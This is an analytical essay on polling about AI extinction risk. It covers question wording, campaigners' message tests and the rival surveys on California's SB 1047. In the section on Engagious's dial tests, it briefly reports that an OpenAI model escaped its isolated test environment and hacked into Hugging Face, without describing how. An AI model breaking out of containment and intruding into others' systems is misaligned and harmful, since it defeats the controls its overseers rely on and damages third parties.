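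AI rose to fifth place when the question was about concern. Forty-six percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 66 percent for nuclear weapons, 53 percent for a pandemic and 52 percent for climate change. An act of God fell in the ranking, since 62 percent thought it likely to end humanity but only 42 percent were concerned about it, presumably because some believers do not dread it. People's concern about an outcome therefore depends on more than how likely they think it is. Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" could refer to how probable people think an outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it.

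In Public First's March poll, 56 percent of respondents were worried about AI, but it ranked sixth of seven dangers by worry. It ranked last as a possible cause of a breakdown in civilisation, with 28 percent considering it a real risk. Among those who put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent, the most common reason, given by 53 percent, was that something else was more likely to destroy human civilisation first.

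Treating the 4 percent as the share of the public that fears extinction from AI would be as misleading as using the 70 percent. A respondent who gave nuclear war a one-in-four chance of ending humanity and AI a one-in-five chance would fear both but still pick nuclear war. The May 2023 statement placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, not above them. The public's rankings support the comparison with pandemics, since AI came fairly close to them, but not the comparison with nuclear war, which ranked far ahead.

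Rankings make it easier to spot concerns that people express too readily. When YouGov asked respondents to rate each threat separately in 2023, a quarter were concerned about an alien invasion. When it asked 1,128 citizens in August 2025 to choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list of eleven, 2 percent chose aliens and 3 percent chose a zombie apocalypse. Sixteen percent chose AI, which ranked fifth behind nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (34), a pandemic (26) and an asteroid (22). Across several Western countries, YouGov found that 9 to 16 percent chose AI and 53 to 65 percent chose nuclear war.

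### Fear of AI before the campaign

Pollsters without a campaigning client did not find much less fear of AI than campaigners' polls did, and neither did pollsters who asked before 2023. This suggests that the campaigners of 2023 did not manufacture the fear.

In January 2023, two months before the pause letter, Monmouth found that 55 percent of people were worried about AI as a threat to human existence and 44 percent were not. In May, Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,415 people and found that 61 percent agreed that AI's uncontrollable effects could be harmful enough to risk humankind's future, while 22 percent disagreed. Later that month, a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,819 people found that 54 percent thought AI posed a danger to humanity and 31 percent thought it would benefit humanity.

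Monmouth had also asked about this in 2015, when 44 percent were worried and 55 percent were not. In 2017 Morning Consult asked 2,200 people whether AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, and 50 percent agreed while 31 percent disagreed. These polls predate AIPI and the campaign of 2023, but not all campaigning, since Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had both made widely reported warnings about AI by 2015.

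The 2015 and 2017 results have two possible explanations. Many Americans may already have been afraid of AI, in which case the campaigners of 2023 drew attention to an existing fear. Or people may, both then and in 2023, have readily agreed with alarming statements without being very afraid.

Several results favour the second reading. Half of Morning Consult's respondents agreed that AI was the *greatest* existential threat, but 4 percent of Rethink Priorities' respondents chose it when they could choose other threats. AI was far bigger news in 2023, so the six years between the polls can't explain the difference. In its April 2023 poll, before mentioning any specific threat, YouGov asked about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43 percent were concerned. Later in the poll, 46 percent were concerned about AI alone. Anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should fear the end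 of humanity, so the second figure should be smaller. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a specific event likelier than a general one that includes it.

A YouGov poll for Yahoo in October 2025 contains a similar oddity. According to Android Central, most of the 1,770 respondents thought that AI would one day destroy humanity, yet 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least a tenth must have accepted both statements. The two are compatible, because AI could destroy humanity without surpassing human intelligence, but it seems more likely that these respondents found each statement plausible as it came up.

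Other results are hard to explain by easy agreement alone. Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose between danger and benefit, so a tendency to say yes would not have favoured either answer, and danger led by 23 points. However, "danger to humanity" is a looser phrase than extinction, and some respondents may have been thinking of job losses. YouGov asked about nine threats, and only 10 percent of respondents were concerned about all of them. A quarter were concerned about an alien invasion. If that quarter is a crude baseline for how many people will express concern about nearly anything, concern about AI was 21 points above it.

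The strongest evidence of real fear is the 11-point rise in worry that Monmouth found between 2015 and 2023. Acquiescence cannot easily explain the rise, because it should distort answers to the same question about equally each time. The rise also exceeds the margin of error for the difference, which would be about 8 points even if the 2015 poll was as imprecise as the 2023 one, whose margin was 5.7 points. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably explains much of the rise. The pause letter and the May statement can't explain it, because both were published after the 2023 poll.

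The campaign may then have added to the fear, but this is less certain. In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported a sudden rise, after six years of tracking, in the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival. YouGov suggested ChatGPT's popularity and the Center for AI Safety's warning as likely reasons, but the two came too close together for a yearly figure to separate their effects.

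The 2023 campaign did not create the majorities, because any pollster who used similar wording could have gotten similar answers. But the majorities are poor evidence of how many people expected AI to cause extinction. They are consistent with a widespread unease about AI that predates the campaign and produces high percentages when the questions are alarming.

A 2018 poll by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, suggests that many Americans were undecided about AI. It found that 32 percent considered AI a threat to humans, 24 percent did not, and 44 percent took neither side. Among those who took a side, 57 percent saw a threat, close to the 62 percent who had agreed with Morning Consult's much stronger statement a year earlier. The two polls differed mainly in how many people gave an opinion.

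### Concern from 2023 to 2026

YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. Its two polls in April 2023 both found 46 percent very or somewhat concerned, even though the second asked about a pause later in the survey and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. Ten percent chose that answer. By late 2024 concern had fallen to 36 percent, according to a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults reported by MarketingProfs.

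Concern dropped in those twenty months even though campaigners published many polls and warnings, which suggests that they could not produce fear at will. The drop also suggests that the 46 percent figure does not reflect a settled conviction. News coverage of extinction had peaked in the spring of 2023, and some of the concern evidently faded with it.

Concern then rose again. YouGov (2025) found 37 percent concerned in March 2025 and 43 percent in June, 16 percent of them very concerned. Each poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the 6-point rise is only just larger than chance could explain. But the share who expected AI to affect society negatively also rose in those three months, from 40 to 47 percent, which makes a real change in mood more likely.

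By 2026 the answers had split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

A general habit of agreeing with alarming statements should have affected both groups equally, so the split suggests that people were responding to something about AI, though not necessarily the risk of extinction. When HuffPost asked about a law that did not exist, respondents' answers depended on which party supposedly backed it. Some liberals may now be expressing distrust of the companies building AI or of the government overseeing them. Liberals' greater concern also does not mean that they rank AI higher among threats. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 12 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of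 Republicans put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. Climate change took up many of the Democrats' choices, with 56 percent selecting it, compared with 12 percent of Republicans.

Several pollsters polled on the subject again in September 2026, while current and former Anthropic employees were warning in the press that AI could kill everyone. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 54 percent who saw a danger to humanity in 2023, because the 2023 question made people choose between danger and benefit. Brian O'Neill, a Quinnipiac computer scientist, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most of the 2,051 adults in a YouGov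 poll feared that AI models would harm people on their own, and that even more feared what people would do with the models.

Public First also asked about extinction again that month, in a poll for Politico. The answer options described the risk in words, not as the percentages used in 2023, when the median answer was 1 percent. According to Blaze News' *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 percent of 2,064 American adults thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. A Russian report of the same poll, 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, adds that 15 percent saw a very small risk and 7 percent none.

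On this scale, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Fear had probably grown since 2023, but the two results can't show by how much, because a person who ticked 1 percent in 2023 might have called the same risk either very small or, given what is at stake, moderate. In the same poll, 48 percent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31 percent wanted it to continue. At least 15 percent of respondents therefore saw a moderate or greater risk that AI would destroy humanity but did not choose a pause.

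## Surveys that tested which warnings persuade

By 2023, many Americans agreed, when pollsters asked, that AI might threaten humanity. Several campaigners ran message tests to learn whether warnings could make people more worried, and which warning worked best.

In the simplest kind of message test, a researcher asks people a question, shows them an article or video, and asks the question again. The change in their answers is the estimated effect. But people who have just watched a video about AI destroying humanity can guess why they are being asked again, and may give a higher answer to please the researcher.

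A better design randomly assigns people to read one of several messages or, as a control, something unrelated. The groups should then be alike in other respects, so if their answers differ by more than sampling error would explain, the message is probably the cause. If 50 percent of those who read a warning support a pause, against 42 percent of the control group, the warning's effect is 8 points. Only the control group's 42 percent could estimate public support, because most of the public has not read the warning. Even that requires a sample that represents the public, and testers often use volunteers because they only need to compare messages.

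Testers usually break the results down by age, sex or party to see which message suits which audience. Such breakdowns easily mislead because they involve so many comparisons. Six messages and ten subgroups make 60, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about three would look significant even if no message had any effect.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's tests

In *Paper Summary*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce threats to human survival, describes a test it ran in December 2022. It recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, the online pool that Rethink Priorities also used, and ran ten surveys of 50 people, each built around one news article or video about the danger of AI. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 percent before they saw the article or video to 20.3 percent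 afterwards.

The Observatory also asked people to list the three most likely causes of extinction, before and after. On average, 40 percent added AI to the list or moved it up, and the Observatory counted them as more aware of the danger. It grouped people who moved AI down with those who changed nothing. If some participants answered more or less at random, as Converse suspected his voters did, this method counted their upward changes as greater awareness without subtracting their downward changes. The average estimate is better evidence because decreases offset increases. But the test had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the 6.8-point rise came from participants giving the answer they thought the researcher wanted.

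In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again 50 to an item.

| Item | Put AI higher among causes of extinction | Rise in average estimate of extinction | Rise in concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on AI going rogue | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a pause | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
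| Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

The Observatory suggested that warnings work better when they come from outlets people trust. More than 80 percent of participants trusted The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time at least somewhat, compared with 55 and 62 percent for the two Fox items. The test can't establish this, because the items differed in much more than the outlet. A well-known computer scientist argued for a pause on CNN, while the Fox video covered the White House's response to concerns about AI. Prolific's users also lean to the left. One reader of the results pointed out that 74 percent of them had preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump, so the sample was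 poorly suited to testing Fox.

With 50 people per item, the margin of error on a share near one half is about 14 points. The gap between 52 and 30 percent only just exceeds what chance could produce for a single pair of items, and seven items make 21 pairs, so a gap that large is more likely to appear by chance in at least one of them. To the Observatory's credit, it published a poor score for an article co-written by Barten, its director.

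#### Support for the letter's actual terms

In the same round of research, the Existential Risk Observatory asked whether AI laboratories should pause training of systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months, and offered "yes", "no" and "maybe" as answers. The share saying yes rose from 24 percent before the articles and videos to 39 percent afterwards. Support rose from 22 to 35 percent for a government moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause.

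The same reader asked whether the 300 people reported for this part were enough, and the Observatory replied that a small sample is plenty for detecting a large change. That is right about the overall rise of 15 points, which is about twice what chance could produce even if different people had answered before and after, but it is wrong about the comparison between outlets.

The 24 percent is the more surprising result, because in the same month Rethink Priorities, also using Prolific, had estimated about twice as much support for a pause, and YouGov had found even more. The Observatory's question followed the letter more closely, and 37 percent answered "maybe" before seeing a warning. The sample was small and unweighted, but the result adds to the doubt that YouGov's majority supported what the letter proposed. Even after a warning, fewer people said yes than had supported a pause in any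 of the polls.

### The Campaign for AI Safety and the charge of a panic campaign

The Campaign for AI Safety, a small group founded by Nik Samoylov, was more open about testing messages in order to persuade. In a 2023 newsletter, Samoylov wrote that he was working towards a handbook on how to communicate extinction risk and call for a moratorium. He invited readers to contribute narratives for testing in surveys, published results for billboards, and ran a trial radio advertisement in Cairns, Australia.

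Some sympathisers had doubts about mass outreach. One reader warned that campaigners could accidentally harm later efforts to influence policy, but was "especially excited" about the narrative testing. A reader of the Observatory's first study objected to counting it as a success when more people had "a new nightmare to stress them out". The Observatory answered that people can handle such emotions and have a right to know.

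Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, described a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" in *2023*, her review of that year for Techdirt. She wrote that it had received half a billion dollars from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. She argued that alarming claims had spread "from mass media, through lobbying efforts, to politicians' talking points".

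She had made the specific charge about message tests earlier that year in a two-part piece, *The AI Panic Campaign*. The newsletter Ben's Bites summarized it in *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, which reports that she named both the Observatory and the Campaign for AI Safety. By this account, the two groups tailored messages by age, sex and politics, and found that "dangerous AI" worked better on Republicans and "superintelligent AI" on Democrats. It also says they exaggerated the threat and then took proposals for severe restrictions to governments.

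Weiss-Blatt was right about the purpose, which both groups stated themselves. There is less evidence for the machine she described, one that could reliably produce fear. The half billion dollars had not gone to a campaign that had two thousand dollars and asked its readers for slogans. The Observatory mostly tested items that news outlets had already run, so its results can't explain why those items appeared. In Techdirt's *2024*, Weiss-Blatt put the movement's funding at $1.6 billion and wrote that the panic had peaked and then fallen. YouGov's polls also show a fall, but it happened while the funding grew, which counts against her account.

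Defenders of the tests can also reply that every cause and industry tests its messages. Companies test advertisements, and parties test attack lines. In California in 2024, a business lobby went further and published the answers to loaded questions of its own. A group that uses a test only to choose its words is not claiming anything about what the public thinks.

### From message test to published poll

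That defence works only if tests and polls stay separate. A group could mix them by publishing the answers people gave after a warning as existing opinion, or by finding the phrase that frightens people most and writing it into a poll.

The Observatory published its pause results under a title beginning "Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium", and concluded that most participants wanted development beyond GPT-4 halted "or considered for a pause". It reached that majority by adding "maybe" answers to "yes" answers. But it also named the items participants had seen and published separate figures from before and after, so readers could tell how the answers had changed. AIPI's second release in August 2023 had left out that context.

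There is little sign that AIPI took its wording from message tests. Neither "dangerous AI" nor "superintelligent AI" occurs in AI Impacts' summary of AIPI's July 2023 questions. AIPI did ask about preventing superintelligent AI in September, but writers on AI had used the word for years, so AIPI could have chosen it without a message test. AIPI openly wanted to shape opinion, which gave it a motive to borrow a phrase that tested well. Showing that it did so would require a test result from before the questionnaire and some evidence that the question-writer had used it.

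A claim that gets high agreement in a poll may still persuade poorly. In AIPI's July poll, 62 percent said, after reading brief arguments, that AI would make people dumber, and 17 percent said smarter. When the research firm Engagious tested the same idea in 2026, it was unpersuasive because people who used AI did not think it was making them dumber. AIPI's respondents had apparently been thinking of other people.

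### Extinction against jobs and children

Later tests compared warnings of extinction with warnings of more familiar harms. In November 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, published *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) with the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October to learn which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition.

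They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked for the most and least compelling. A message scores well if people pick it as most compelling more often than as least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly, as AIPI's respondents had done with its list of dangers.

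Warnings about jobs were the most persuasive, followed by warnings about children, with weapons some way behind. Existential risk came last overall. According to the study's abstract, it was the lowest theme "across all demographics", but in the results it ranked last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Each theme had three messages, so one bad message could greatly lower a theme's average. A single message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real did this to mental health, which would otherwise have averaged about zero. Jobs won, but people in focus groups who cared a great deal about their jobs rarely connected the danger with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. An issue can therefore do best in a message test without getting anyone to contact a legislator. A proposal for similar tests on Manifund, a site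 where donors fund projects, lists this among the ways the work could fail.

Trippenbach and colleagues attributed the weakness of extinction warnings to people avoiding reminders of death, underestimating exponential growth, and engaging poorly with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The first reason fits badly with other evidence, since nuclear war also means death and Americans rank it first among likely causes of extinction. The study addresses a version of this problem in a footnote on *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that moved public opinion. It attributes the film's effect to viewers knowing about Hiroshima and many of them remembering bombed cities. If so, the obstacle for AI warnings is the lack of a precedent more than the thought of dying.

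### The effect of a real incident

Engagious's dial tests offer some support for that explanation. In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial up or down as they listen, showing researchers which sentences appeal to them and which put them off. Engagious's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women.

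In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with that story. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they no longer saw talk of catastrophic risk as scaremongering.

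Engagious changed other things between rounds, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. In the second script, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced the line about people getting dumber with one about AI being dehumanising. It also gave no sample sizes and did not name a client. Engagious tested a "techno-optimistic" script for the other side too, and reported that participants disbelieved its promises of longer lives and endlessly patient tutors. But Engagious itself called that script's arguments weak, so a stronger script might have done better.

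### Andrew Ng's objection

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, objected in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026) to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He wrote that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. He cited a large British study in which messages about extinction largely failed, while messages about warfare and the environment did better, and those about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. He feared that a flood of one-sided claims on those subjects would follow and lead to bad laws.

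The objection is stronger against the Seismic study than against the 2023 tests. The Observatory and the Campaign for AI Safety tested warnings about the danger they feared most. Trippenbach and colleagues also take extinction seriously, but they recommend talking about jobs and children because those themes can build demand for rules on AI. A parent who signs a petition about chatbots may not know that its organisers worry mainly about something else.

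This does not make the warnings false. Ng agreed that job losses, autonomous warfare and children's welfare deserve serious attention. A campaigner can sincerely worry about several things and lead with the one that people listen to. Ng was not neutral either, since he used the same letter to support a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development.

Campaigners have not always followed the test results. Seismic advised against leading with extinction, but months later, in April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described a gathering in Berkeley where people who make videos about romance novels and climate change learned how to tell their followers that rogue AI could wipe out humankind.

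### How far campaigners can create acceptance

The extinction warning came last in Seismic's test, even though campaigners had repeated it for nearly three years with the support of famous scientists. This suggests that campaigners cannot create acceptance at will. The warning could still have had some effect despite ranking last. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes a University of Zurich experiment with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, in which stories of future catastrophe raised concern, although present harms worried people more.

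Brief exposure to warnings can change survey answers substantially. Noah Wilson, an advocate of building a mass movement for AI safety, found in a pilot that 79 percent of participants reported more concern about catastrophic risks after about three minutes of material. He asked people whether their concern had changed, which encourages them to give the answer they think the researcher wants even more than asking the same question before and after does. The Observatory measured its effects immediately and did not check whether they lasted, though it cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. These tests therefore show that campaigners can change people's answers within a session, but leave open whether people's views would still be different a month later.

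Events seem to matter at least as much as wording. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, received far more attention in September 2026 than Geoffrey Hinton's warning did in May 2023. It attributed the difference to a public backlash against AI that was absent when Hinton spoke. Engagious's second round suggests the same. Campaigners can prepare a story for when a system breaks out of its test environment, but they can't control when that happens.

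Advocates may not need the public to believe that AI could cause extinction. In Engagious's first round, participants supported all six proposed measures, including government testing and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Paul Roe had pointed out that an audience can accept a threat but reject the response. These participants did the reverse, because their concerns about jobs, children and privacy gave them enough reason to support the measures.

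## Rival polls on California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 to regulate the most powerful AI models. As amended on 3 July, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train, as well as very large modifications of such models. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, guard the model against unauthorised access and be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage, and add reasonable safeguards. The state's attorney general could have sued developers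 who broke these rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the final bill also required yearly outside audits and protected employees who reported dangers. Both houses passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

The dispute over wording that began in 2023 had lacked a clean test because pollsters on different sides had asked about different measures. Supporters and opponents of SB 1047, however, both polled Californians on the bill within the same four months. Two of the polls, taken less than a week apart, had 65 and 28 percent in favour. The test is still imperfect because Wiener substantially amended the bill on 15 August, between some of the polls.

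None of the groups that paid for these polls was neutral. Senator Scott Wiener's office listed three sponsors of the bill: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. In May, the Center's lobbying arm commissioned a survey, published as David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). AIPI, the campaigning institute behind the 2023 polls, was not a sponsor, but its *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage* (2023) reported a survey it had run with Encode Justice. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposed the bill, hired the firm Bold Decision, and Rosenblatt (2024) reported the results in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*.

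| Dates, 2024 | Client | Sample | What respondents read | Support | Oppose | Support, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely voters, telephone and online | the bill's duties and the dangers, no case against | 77% | not given | – |
| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians, online | a summary, then arguments for and against | 59% | 20% | 75% |
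| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 voters, online | wording not in the release | 65% | 25% | 72% |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely voters, online | a new agency, fines and departing companies, no case for | 28% | 46% | 38% |
| Late August | AIPI | not given | the July summary, then arguments for and against | 70% | not given | – |
| 13–14 September | AIPI, with questions agreed with a critic | 1,018 likely voters, online | a fuller summary, then arguments against and for | 62% | 25% | 71% |

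The two early August polls differ by 37 points on support. Based on their stated margins of error, chance could account for about 6 of those points. One pollster interviewed voters and the other likely voters, but that difference can hardly explain the rest. Most of the gap must come from what respondents read.

### Support that seemed to rise

Support for the bill in AIPI's polls rose from 59 to 65 to 70 percent over the summer, but the first two polls suggest that Californians were not warming to it. Between the July poll (AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey*, 2024) and the early August poll (AIPI's release), opposition rose almost as much as support, from 20 to 25 percent, while the undecided fell from 22 to about 10 percent. Among people who took a side, support slipped from 75 to 72 percent.

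Over the same four weeks, support rose from 74 to 83 percent for safety measures, from 73 to 83 for cybersecurity rules, and from 70 to 80 for liability for catastrophic harm. So many people are unlikely to have formed a view on three provisions in a month. A change in the sample or the questionnaire would produce the same pattern. The 6-point rise in overall support is also within the combined margin of error of about 7 points. The American Prospect gives no figure for opposition alongside the 70 percent, so the level of support among those who took a side is unknown.

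AIPI emphasized tech workers in its July release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, which reported 64 percent support among them but did not give the number interviewed. If tech workers were a tenth of the sample, the margin of error on that figure would be about 16 points.

Economic Security Project Action, which called itself a co-sponsor of the bill, paid for YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), which surveyed 1,136 voters nationwide from 11 to 13 September. The wording was almost the same as in the May poll and included no case against the bill. The result was also almost the same, with 78 percent in support and 12 percent opposed. YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, this time without a "not sure" option, and 80 percent said he should sign.

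Economic Security Project Action, the poll's client, put the 80 percent figure in the headline of *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). In July, AIPI had asked Californians nearly the same question but let them say they were unsure. Fifty-two percent wanted Newsom to sign the bill, 14 percent wanted a veto and 34 percent did not know. Among those who gave an opinion, 79 percent favored signing. The two polls may therefore reflect much the same opinion, and differ because of the "unsure" option.

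### The Chamber's question and AIPI's

The Chamber got its result into Politico's California newsletter just before the legislature's final votes but did not at first publish the full poll. Garrison Lovely, a journalist sympathetic to the bill, obtained the wording and published it in The American Prospect.

Before asking about the bill, Bold Decision told respondents that, according to unnamed experts, AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. It then asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry, and 80 percent said very or somewhat important. The question on SB 1047 came next and ended with a request for respondents' views "given everything you just read". AIPI had asked its July question on the bill before respondents read anything else.

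The Chamber's description began with a new state agency that would "determine how AI models can be developed", which is partly right. The bill's text at the time would have created a Board of Frontier Models and, under it, a Frontier Model Division. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later described the board as a new state agency to oversee the development of these models. But the Chamber's wording suggests a body that approves designs, while the division would mainly have reviewed developers' reports, issued guidance and, from 2027, set the amount of computing power at which the rules applied. AIPI's summary made the opposite mistake by leaving out the new body, although a later question in the July poll asked about it.

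The Chamber then wrote that "small startup companies" might face fines in the tens of millions of dollars. Fines of that size were possible. A court could impose up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training on a first violation and up to 30 percent on a later one, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just above the threshold. But it was misleading to suggest that small startups would pay them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had stressed in an earlier analysis that the bill affected only models costing over $100 million in computing power, more than a small company could normally spend.

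The threshold in the July text had one gap. The text also covered any company that modified an existing covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the amount that defined a new one, however little the company had spent. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), closed the gap by adding a minimum cost of $10 million. The Chamber could therefore point to a real, if remote, way for the July text to cover a smaller firm, but it could not honestly present such firms as the bill's main subjects.

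The Chamber also said that companies would be fined "if they don't implement orders from state bureaucrats". The bill did not give the division power to issue such orders. Developers had to "consider" its guidance, and only a court could fine them, after a lawsuit.

Lovely's rebuttal on fines is also flawed. He wrote that the attorney general could sue if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. That was true of the bill after 15 August, but the Chamber polled earlier, when the text allowed a fine for breaking the rules even if nobody had been hurt. AIPI made the same mistake in July. Its summary made the bill sound milder than it was by saying developers would be liable "if their models cause catastrophic harm and they did not take appropriate precautions".

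The Chamber's last claim, that some people thought companies might leave the state, was a fair account of what opponents said. AIPI included it too, along with the charge that supporters were "fear mongering" and the worry that small and open-source developers would suffer most. AIPI also gave the supporters' arguments about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Bold Decision did not tell its respondents that the bill had anything to do with safety. Neither pollster mentioned the $100 million threshold, which would have done the most to answer the worry about small developers.

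A Chamber spokeswoman told Lovely that the question came directly from language in the bill. The bill's opening findings mention startups, but as businesses that should have access to computing power.

Wiener called the Chamber's question the most manipulative "push poll question" he had ever seen and said it described a bill nobody had written. A Democratic strategist with no role in the campaign called it badly biased and AIPI's "a much fairer question". It was plainly a push question, but the survey was not a push poll as pollsters define the term, because Bold Decision interviewed an ordinary sample and the Chamber eventually released the wording. Rosenblatt's summary went further than the question and reported voters' "great concern" that bills like SB 1047 would hurt innovation and jobs. None of the five published questions was about that concern. Respondents had read that companies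 might leave and take jobs with them, and 46 percent then opposed the bill.

The May poll was also one-sided, though it attracted less criticism. David Binder Research gave respondents three frightening examples and mentioned no drawbacks of the bill, although it made no false claims like the Chamber's. Anyone who discards the Chamber's 28 percent because of loaded wording should also discard the May poll's 77 percent.

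The slanted polls are still informative when taken together. Fewer than half of respondents opposed the bill when given only the case against it, while more than three quarters supported it in the polls that gave only the case for it. Averaging the Chamber's result with YouGov's national one gives 53 percent for the bill and 29 percent against. This average is only a rough guide, because the two slants may not be equally strong and the samples came from different populations, but it suggests that people with little information about the bill leaned towards supporting it.

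### The questions Colson and Ball wrote together

In September AIPI tried to settle the matter with a new poll. Its director, Daniel Colson, wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. AIPI published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

Their opening question described the bill more fully than AIPI had before. It mentioned safety protocols, audits, certification, lawsuits by the attorney general and "a new state board to regulate these AI models". That last phrase probably overstated the board's role, because under the bill's final text another state agency would write the rules and the board would approve them. The opponents' argument, about concentration of power in the AI industry and harm to open-source AI, came before the supporters' argument about cyberattacks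 and biological weapons.

In the poll that a critic helped word, 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Among those who took a side, 71 percent backed it, compared with 72 percent in AIPI's early August poll and 75 percent in July. The critic's involvement made almost no difference, which is good evidence that the wording of AIPI's earlier questions had not produced the majority support.

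The supporters' lead shrank from 37 points to 26 and then to 15 over two further questions. After respondents read a longer set of arguments, 54 percent agreed more with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When the question also named prominent people and groups on each side, 48 percent agreed more with the supporters and 33 percent with the opponents, while 19 percent were unsure.

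In these questions, respondents chose which side had the better case rather than saying whether they supported the bill, so the decline may partly reflect the different question. The longer arguments also included points missing from the opening question, such as the view that the federal government should deal with long-term risks. But people with firm opinions would be unlikely to change their answers this much within a few minutes.

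Democrats went from 68 percent support on the opening question to 61 percent agreement with the supporters' arguments, and to 50 percent once they saw the names of supporters and critics. Republicans went from 53 to 46 to 47 percent. The critics included two well-known Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, while the supporters included Elon Musk. Many Democrats probably took the names as a guide to what someone like them should think, as HuffPost's respondents had done with an imaginary law. The question also gave each side's reasons, so the names may not account for the whole change.

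AIPI reported all three results but put the first, and most favourable, in its headline.

The two men also asked who should regulate AI. Forty-seven percent thought California should take the lead if Congress did not act, while 34 percent wanted to leave regulation to the federal government. The Chamber had found 51 percent for federal regulation and 25 percent for state regulation. These results are compatible, because a voter who prefers a national law may still want a state law if no national law is coming, and only the joint poll's question included that condition.

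#### What the collaboration could settle

When both sides write a poll's questions together, each can veto the other's loaded phrases, and neither can easily disown the result. Joint wording is also cheap, and nothing prevents campaigners from using it more often.

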